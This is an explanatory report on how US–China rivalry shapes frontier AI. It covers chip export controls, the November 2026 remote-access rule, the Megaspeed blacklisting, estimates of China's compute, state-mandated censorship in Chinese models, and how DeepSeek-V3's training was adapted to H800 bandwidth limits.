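# How US–China competition shapes frontier AI models and their regulation

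## What pressures act on Chinese and American AI developers?

A small number of companies in the United States and China make the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind such models at about 90 per cent. Both governments treat the models as a matter of national security. Since October 2022 Washington has limited the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, and in June 2026 it also restricted, for a few weeks, who could use two American models. Beijing requires Chinese developers to keep certain political content out of their models' answers, and in October 2026 it proposed its own export controls on AI technology.

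These policies probably explain some of the differences between Chinese and American models. But developers also want customers, borrow each other's published methods and train on text that varies by language, and any of these can explain a given difference about as well as government policy can.

### How a developer makes and offers a model

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Much of that money buys compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Compute comes from AI chips, processors built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. Large models need many chips working together, so developers care about interconnect bandwidth (how fast chips can exchange data) as well as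 the speed of each chip.

Because chips are physical goods, governments can apply an old legal tool to them, the export control, which requires a government licence to send goods, software or technology to certain countries or persons. The weakness of export controls is remote access, meaning the use of chips or a model in another country over the internet, without importing them. The US government did not introduce a licence rule for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies until 19 November 2026 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

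AI models learn from the data they are trained on. A government can regulate which data a developer may use. Less visibly, it can also shape what people publish, some of which becomes training data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in an open training dataset matched material from Chinese state-coordinated media.

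Governments have less direct control over a model's design. One common design is a mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a small share of the model's parameters, so a very large model costs less to run. Developers also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, used it to train smaller models to reason like its R1 model. A company with access to a rival's model can also use that model's outputs as training data.

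Developers then add guardrails, which are training or filtering that makes a model decline or alter certain answers. When a user raises a restricted subject, the model may refuse to answer, or it may deflect by answering evasively or changing the subject. A regulator can demand guardrails and test them before a model's public release. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter in the provider's own service affects only that service, while a restriction in the weights is present in every copy of the model. Developers often use both, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring as a deliberate strategy.

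When developers release a model, they choose how much access to give. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host, but they can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. No one can recall published weights, so a government that wants to stop an open-weight model has to act before release. It can order a closed model withdrawn at any time. Developers also need chips for inference, which means running the finished model to get answers. Recent gains have come increasingly from extra compute at this stage, so a chip shortage can hold a developer back long after training ends.

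### Who regulates and who builds

In the United States, the Commerce Department holds most of the legal power over AI exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models. The White House acts through executive orders. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (June 2026) described the resulting policy as a mix of company-specific interventions, voluntary testing and procurement guidelines, with few published standards and no progress in Congress. The agencies' roles are also unsettled. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group (2 December 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule that BIS issued.

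In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and public AI services, and can fine companies or shut them down. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu) reports that, by the CAC's own count, 238 generative AI services completed its filing process in 2024. The Ministry of Commerce handles technology leaving the country.

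The leading American developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok), and Meta also competes. Their flagship models are mostly closed. China's developers include Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open-weight models. Alibaba owns a large cloud business, while DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and has no cloud of its own, so the same chip rule may not hurt them equally.

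### Four routes of influence

Governments pressure these companies through access to chips, control over who may use a model, rules on what a model may say, and the argument that a rival will win.

A developer short of chips can train a smaller model, run fewer experiments, rent compute abroad, buy domestic chips or redesign its model to need less compute. American policy has tried to restrict several of these options. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes controls that began with chips, then extended to the software and machinery for making them, and later to the components of that machinery. The controls also restrict "U.S. persons" who support certain production in Chinese chip plants, according to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025). In January 2026, however, BIS eased licensing for one class of advanced chip, according to the law firm Mayer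 Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Beijing's own restrictions may also keep Nvidia chips from Chinese developers. After Washington agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, Chinese authorities reportedly barred companies from buying it, according to GPS Daily's *The US-China chip war in dates*.

Both governments have sought to control who may use AI models after they are built. In June 2026, a US order required Anthropic to hold licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. China's October proposal could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters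 or more, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or technology already in the public domain. Public consultation on the proposal closed on 15 November.

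Rules on what a model may say come mainly from China. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require providers to keep out content that, for example, incites subversion or undermines national unity, and services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch. The US government can influence developers more softly through its purchasing, because companies that want government contracts have a reason to meet its terms.

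Officials use the argument that a rival will win to justify policies that affect developers, and companies use it to justify moving fast, though it has no legal force itself. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said of technologies such as semiconductors that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) places the remark three weeks before the first chip rule. People draw opposite policies from the argument. Rhodium Group describes one camp, which includes Anthropic, that wants tighter controls while the American lead in compute lasts and holds that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows too. The other camp, which includes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, expects tighter controls to speed up China's drive for self-reliance and would rather keep Chinese companies dependent on American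 chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* records much the same split among those who lobby Congress, but adds that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance.

Both camps rely on a belief about the capability gap, the distance between the best American and Chinese models, measured in test scores or months. News from one side also puts pressure on the other. AsiaOne reported that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions.

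The United States and China have still found some room to cooperate despite their rivalry. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open when they met again in Shenzhen two months later (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

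### Timeline, October 2022 to early December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States imposes export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | The Wire China |
| 15 August 2023 | China's Interim Measures for generative AI take effect | Pan and Xu |
| October 2023 | The United States updates its chip controls | CSIS |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
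| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from January | Morrison Foerster |
| 13 January 2026 | BIS eases licensing for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China | Mayer Brown |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department requires licences for foreign use of Anthropic's two most advanced models | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to set up an AI safety channel | CBS News |
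| 16 October 2026 | China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies | Chan |
| 19 November 2026 | The BIS rule on remote access takes effect; Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Morrison Foerster; Ng |

### Why cause is hard to establish

A simple comparison of Chinese and American models cannot separate the effects of law, training data, market and language, because all of these vary with a model's country of origin. If a Chinese model declines to discuss a protest that an American model describes in detail, Chinese law is an obvious possible reason. But the model may also have had little to learn from, because decades of censorship have removed accounts of protests from the Chinese internet. Its developer may have had different customers in mind, or less money and fewer chips. Liu and colleagues note this limitation in their own comparison across countries.

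Researchers can partly separate these pressures. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in Chinese and (for all but one) in English. The language of the question affected the answers, but much less than where the developer was based, which counts against Chinese-language training data as the full explanation. The gap between Chinese and other models also shrank on the 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against a general difference in quality or market. Pan and Xu conclude that these alternatives to the legal explanation cannot account for the whole gap, though they may account for part of it. They also state that their study does not establish cause.

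Some of the slant that a reader might blame on Chinese regulation also appears in an American model, apparently because of its training text. Waight and colleagues had people compare GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and in English. For questions about China, the raters judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 per cent of the time.

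The effect of hardware limits is also hard to isolate. Meinhardt and colleagues plausibly link Chinese developers' preference for mixture-of-experts designs to the shortage of compute under American export controls. But the French company Mistral had already used the design without facing such controls, and lower computing costs appeal to any developer.

### Three grades of evidence

Claims about the effects of the rivalry rest on evidence of very different strength, and three grades are worth keeping apart.

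The weakest evidence is a developer's or official's stated reason for doing something. Sullivan's remark is one example. Another is from October 2026, when China's commerce ministry called its proposed export controls necessary for national security and for keeping AI under human control. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that the same proposal could be a response to Western "sovereignty" requirements on technology. Both accounts may be true. A stated reason is fair evidence of motive, though it may be tailored to its audience, but it is poor evidence that the policy worked.

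One of Pan and Xu's Chinese models, a version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused about 10 per cent of the questions in Chinese. The three later Chinese models refused between 32 and 60 per cent, while American models showed little change over the same period. This before-and-after comparison fits the legal explanation, but it includes only one Chinese model from before the Measures, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness equally well.

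The strongest evidence comes from experiments that vary one thing. Liu and colleagues gave models the same political request and changed only the setting, from China to a foreign country or an invented place. Each model's data and architecture stayed the same, so any difference in refusals must come from the setting. The experiment can show what triggers a refusal, but not which stage of development introduced the trigger. Waight and colleagues gave an open-weight model additional training on different sets of Chinese documents. State-scripted news made its answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable than general Chinese text did.

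Nobody can run an experiment of this kind on the chip controls as a whole, because there is only one Chinese AI industry and it has been subject to them since 2022. Estimates of what it would have done without the controls depend on stated reasons, before-and-after comparisons and modelling, and the modelling is sensitive to its assumptions. In Rhodium Group's strict-enforcement scenario, American compute in 2030 is either 5 or 17 times what Chinese firms can use, depending on how quickly China's own chip production grows.

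## Which chips can Chinese developers use, and how much computing power do they have?

To get compute, Chinese developers can buy the American chips that Washington allows, rent better ones abroad, use chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, or obtain smuggled hardware. Buying and renting both became harder in November 2026. There is no public count of their total compute, and estimates of how far China trails the United States differ by a factor of about four.

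### How the rules measure a chip

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both a processing speed limit and an interconnect bandwidth limit of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached both, so the company kept the chip's processing speed, cut its interconnect to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the newer H100, which it sold there as the H800. Chinese buyers got full-speed processors with slower links between them, a handicap that DeepSeek's engineers later worked around.

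BIS closed this path a year later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule dropped the interconnect limit. It measured a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), and by how much of that performance the maker packs into each square millimetre of silicon. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits each number in the calculation takes up. Halving the bit length typically doubles a chip's speed, so the product stays about the same whichever number format the maker advertises.

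Specification sheets usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, so TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros, which the rule ignores. Without the shortcut the speed is 989.5 trillion, and 989.5 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, has a TPP of 148 × 16, or 2,368. The main control applied from 4,800 and a lower band began at 2,400, so the H20 avoided both, the lower one by 32 points.

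| Nvidia chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Interconnect (GB per second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
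| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | Licences case by case since January 2026 |

TPP is a good guide to a chip's usefulness for training but a poorer one for inference. When a model writes an answer, the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each new piece of text, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but faster memory, and because the interconnect limit had been removed, Nvidia could also give it full-speed links. Chinese companies therefore had good reason to want the H20 for serving models to customers, even though it was weak by the government's measure.

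### Changing rules on sales, 2025 and 2026

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have let close allies buy freely and capped most other countries at 790 million TPP each over several years, or roughly 50,000 H100s. It was partly meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the rule only in November 2026. Morrison Foerster note that the delay left companies unsure for 18 months which parts of its guidance still applied.

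In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and any other chip with similar memory or interconnect speed, implicitly admitting that a limit on TPP alone was too narrow. In July it said it would grant those licences, but by then Beijing had become the obstacle. The CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and the reported ban on buying it followed. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had also ordered new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. These steps guarantee customers for Huawei and its rivals, and they mean that a low count of Nvidia chips in China is partly Beijing's choice.

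The H200 is a far stronger chip, with the H100's processing speed and more memory. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to sell the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review under strict conditions. For each product, an exporter could ship to China and Macau no more than half the quantity it shipped to American customers, and it had to show that Chinese orders would not take factory capacity from American ones. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers to prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely.

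The American side then stopped sales. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200, although the government had approved some sales. Nvidia made this decision itself and could reverse it without a change in the law. Jensen Huang, who favours selling to China, was briefly out of his post as chief executive at the time and returned on 23 November.

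### Renting chips abroad

For most of this period, Chinese companies could lawfully rent remote access to chips they were not allowed to buy. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, traces this gap to January 2009, when BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export because no hardware or software changed hands. BIS repeated the opinion in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import H100s and rent them to a customer in Hangzhou.

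The House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but the administration acted first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. It regulates the chips rather than treating rental as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of compute to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it later takes on such customers. BIS reviews applications case by case.

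"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. That is a small cluster by current standards. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips for experiments or a modest service, but not enough in one place to train a large model. An operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing a large order among several buildings, because the rule counts "linked" data centres that share workloads and data as one system, according to Morrison Foerster. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the counting method before the deadline of 19 January 2027.

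Operators of overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and certain other countries must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). They have to check the direct and indirect owners of the company that signs the contract, since a Chinese company can rent computing power through a subsidiary in Singapore. Chip exporters and foreign chip factories have similar duties.

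BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. ByteDance and Alibaba both run very large ones. An operator could presumably keep serving both companies for that purpose without a licence. Someone would then have to check that the same chips were not also training a language model, and the two uses can't be told apart from outside the chip.

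A separate part of the rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. The exemption does not cover the rule on Chinese customers, so an American operator in Johor still needs a licence to rent a large cluster to a Chinese customer.

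Data centres already supplying such customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier rentals. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, which is understandable given the two opinions on file.

### Megaspeed and the first weeks of the rule

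Renting differs from diversion, in which someone imports chips lawfully into one country and then sends them to a barred user. Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, is under investigation for suspected diversion. It also rented compute to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

According to the US government's account, reported by ABC News, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department then took over a criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The public record so far gives grounds for suspicion but doesn't establish how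 many chips, if any, were diverted.

The case set off an argument inside the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and his department and the National Security Council drafted the remote-access rule that followed within days. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This may matter in practice because BIS will have to interpret and enforce definitions it did not draft.

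On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to its Entity List, which bars companies from receiving controlled American technology without a licence. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), the stated reason was a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, which is a lower standard than proof of diversion. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, belongs to Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied any diversion and promised to use all legal avenues against it, according to Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026).

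The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to name Megaspeed's subsidiaries one by one. A 2025 rule would have extended the blacklist automatically to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company's owners can in principle keep operating through an affiliate that BIS has not named. The new duty to trace ownership partly closes this gap, but only for customers with a parent in an embargoed country.

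Malaysia has moved quickly to comply. Four days before the rule, AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that the country was considering a law to monitor how data centres use high-performance chips. The trade minister then told operators to follow the American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). After the blacklisting, Malaysia's investment authority prepared a notice advising every data centre in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Tan also cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had operated Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba.

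The commercial effect is harder to judge so soon. Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved. In *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, Mustaffa (2026) spoke to a property consultant in Johor who said that investors had become choosier but had not left, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former project manager based in Shanghai said that up to half the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen", though this is one anonymous person's guess. The same source also said that operators had reserved electricity well ahead of demand, so some of that capacity might never have opened anyway.

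China's commerce ministry responded to the rule on 17 November. It accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and third countries, and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to the state-run Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The statement did not name any specific measure.

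### What Chinese chips can replace

Huawei's Ascend series is the main domestic alternative. Huawei says the Ascend 910C performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 12,800, about four-fifths that of an H100. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022 and has since introduced much faster chips. Huawei's 2025 roadmap listed the next Ascend chip, the 950PR, at one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a lower TPP of 8,000. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking several hundred of them into one system. This works but uses much more electricity, which is easier to get in China than advanced chips are.

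Specifications also leave out software and reliability. Most AI developers have built their tools around Nvidia's software, and moving a large training run to Huawei's Ascend chips takes engineering time. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia for training while keeping Ascend for inference. The episode is evidence that switching was hard, but Huawei has had more than a year to improve since then, so it is weaker evidence of what Ascend can do now.

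Supply may be the tighter limit. Huawei cannot lawfully use the leading Taiwanese chip factories, and Chinese factories lack the most advanced lithography machines because Dutch export rules block their sale to China. Advanced AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which the US has restricted since December 2024. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Officials defending export controls have a reason to give low estimates, and companies often deliver less than they plan.

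The November rule is also meant to stop Chinese chip designers from using foreign factories by ordering in another company's name. A Taiwanese factory had made processor parts that ended up in Huawei's Ascend chips after an intermediary placed the order. Factories must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and the rule now gives designers from restricted countries fewer ways to show that a chip isn't one.

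Huawei has domestic competition. In September 2026 Alibaba's chief executive called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China. Alibaba can use such chips in its own cloud without first persuading outside customers to change their software.

### How much compute China has

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has put China's compute at 5 per cent of America's, a ratio of 20 to 1. He knows the Chinese industry from the inside, but his company would benefit if officials believed China's compute shortage was severe. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found a much smaller gap. In its dataset of large AI computing clusters, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of 5 to 1. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners have become more secretive about theirs since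 the export controls began.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. Pilz and colleagues assigned clusters to the country where they stand, so a Malaysian data centre full of Alibaba's workloads does not count as Chinese. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access through overseas data centres could supply roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, ABC News reported. If the same share had applied to the 2025 dataset, China's 15 per cent would have become 22.5 per cent and the ratio would have fallen from 5 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1. This is only an illustration, because the years do not match, but it shows that counting compute by who uses it rather than where it stands can raise China's share by half.

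One-third is also the most that the new rule could take away on that forecast. Licences, the exception for recommender systems, rentals below 12 million TPP and customers who successfully hide their ownership would all reduce the loss.

Smuggling is the least certain part of the total, and nobody can observe it directly. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That median is not far below Kessler's figure for Huawei's total output in 2025, so any estimate of the share of its compute that China makes itself depends heavily on how many chips are assumed to be smuggled.

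Chip counts can also mislead. The Ascend 910C contains two processor dies, so an estimate in dies is twice as large as the same estimate in finished chips. Yearly production is also a poor guide to the total in use, because Chinese companies are still running many A800s, H800s and H20s that they bought lawfully. Forecasts such as Rhodium Group's for 2030 require further assumptions.

The companies expect the remote-access rule to hurt them but have not said by how much. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for its next models. Alibaba said a day later that it was still assessing the rule, which could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. It had just reported quarterly capital spending of 50.5 billion yuan (US$7.6 billion), up 60 per cent on the year before, so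 it can afford chips if it can find a lawful seller. Lau's warning is the most direct evidence so far that Chinese developers were relying on rented chips to train their next models. Both companies have reasons to prepare shareholders for bad news, but investors in an AI company do not welcome a warning about training schedules.

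## How have chip limits changed the design of Chinese models?

The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek's engineers later explained in detail how they had adapted the model to their chips. American rules changed how they divided the training work among those chips, and probably also how many chips they had. The link to chip limits is weaker for the features that make Chinese models cheap to run, because those features save money on any chip and American developers use several of them too.

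### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which have slower links between chips than H100s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) states that Nvidia cut the speed of these links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s) "for regulatory compliance". Those figures count both directions, so an H800 can send data at 200 GB/s, or about 160 in practice. The fast links connect only the eight chips inside one machine. Data going to another machine passes through a network card at 50 GB/s, or about 40 in practice. DeepSeek gave every chip its own network card to make up for some of the lost speed.

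Link speed matters because V3 is too large for one chip. Its 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB at one byte each, and an H800 has 80 GB of memory. Engineers have to split the model across many chips, and some ways of splitting it need far more communication than others.

Tensor parallelism needs a great deal of communication between chips. It divides a single matrix multiplication among several chips, which have to combine their partial results in every layer before the model can continue. Zhao and colleagues avoided it in training because the H800's reduced bandwidth between chips made it inefficient. They still use it selectively for inference, where it can produce an answer sooner.

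DeepSeek relied on pipeline parallelism and expert parallelism for training. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different chips, so data moves from chip to chip as on an assembly line. Expert parallelism divides the experts, the parts of a mixture-of-experts model that each process some of the text, among chips. Both methods can leave chips idle while they wait for data. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, reduces this waiting by letting a chip calculate on one batch of text while it exchanges data for another. However, managing this communication during training occupied up to 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each H800 chip, leaving them unavailable for the model's calculations.

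DeepSeek also changed the model itself to reduce traffic between machines. V3 breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and in most layers a router sends each token to eight of 256 experts. In the arrangement Zhao and colleagues describe, eight machines hold 32 experts each. A token whose eight experts sat on eight different machines would have to cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four machines. One copy goes to each machine, and the faster internal links carry it to the right chips, which at least halves the network time compared with the worst case. Because of this limit, the router must sometimes skip an expert with a higher score.

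Of these measures, avoiding tensor parallelism is most directly connected to export controls. InfoQ (2025) reported that Moonshot AI also trained its Kimi K2 model on H800s. jianyuh's (2025) summary of the training set-up in *Read on Kimi-K2* lists pipeline, expert and data parallelism (in which groups of chips train copies of the model on different text) but no tensor parallelism. K2's architecture closely follows V3's, so it is not an independent test of the connection. Meta had H100s with full-speed links and used tensor parallelism to train Llama 3.1 405B. But Llama 3.1 is a dense model, meaning that every token uses all the parameters, so it had no experts to spread across chips.

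It is less clear that chip limits explain the four-machine limit. An H800's internal link is four times as fast as its network card. On an uncut H100, the internal link would be nine times as fast as the card, so it would make even more sense to send one copy to each machine and distribute it from there. DeepSeek fitted the limit to the H800, but a company with H100s would have had much the same reason to adopt it.

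Regulation also seems to have kept the cluster small. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to "policy and regulatory constraints" but do not name them. Unlike slow links between chips, a shortage of chips gives developers a reason to reduce the total amount of calculation.

### Savings that would pay on any chip

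V3 needs much less calculation and memory than its size suggests. Zhao and colleagues compared it with a dense model from Alibaba and another from Meta.

| Model | Parameters (billion) | Parameters used per token (billion) | Training calculation per token (billion operations) | Stored context per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 250 | 70 KB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 | 72 | 394 | 328 KB |
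| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 | 2,448 | 516 KB |

The low figure for calculation comes mainly from the mixture-of-experts design. But this design also increases communication, because tokens have to travel to their experts and back, so slow links alone would be an odd reason to choose it. A shortage of total compute or a wish to save money makes more sense as a reason, though an outsider can't easily tell which a developer had in mind.

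The low figure for stored context comes from multi-head latent attention. While a model writes an answer, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. V3 compresses these numbers before storing them. For a text of 100,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 52 GB, well over half the memory of an H800, while V3 would need about 7 GB. Any company that serves many customers at once would want this saving.

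DeepSeek also did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory the weights need, and it helps with slow links by halving the traffic on the way to the experts. DeepSeek's engineers first tried 8-bit training on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and found a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25 per cent. Zhao and colleagues believe V3 was the first large open model to use 8-bit training, although Nvidia's software had supported it for some time.

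V3 also answers faster by drafting an extra token at each step and checking it in parallel with its next calculation. The draft is right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, so the model writes about 1.8 times as fast.

### Why link speed limits how fast a model answers

Zhao and colleagues show why bandwidth matters with a calculation about inference. They assume that each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, the eight that the router picks and one that every token uses. V3 represents a token as about 7,000 numbers, each of which takes one byte on the way to the expert and two on the way back.

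Data per exchange = (1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 = 6.05 million bytes

Time per exchange at 50 GB/s = 120.96 microseconds

The system alternates between two batches, exchanging data for one while it computes the other. If the computation takes no longer than the exchange, each layer takes as long as two exchanges, or 241.92 microseconds. V3 has 61 layers, so each new token takes 14.76 milliseconds, and the model can write at most about 67 tokens a second for each user.

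At 900 GB/s, the exchange takes 6.72 microseconds. The same calculation then gives 0.82 milliseconds per token, or about 1,200 tokens a second. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would need two and a half minutes at the lower speed and about eight seconds at the higher one. Both speeds are theoretical limits, and real systems are slower.

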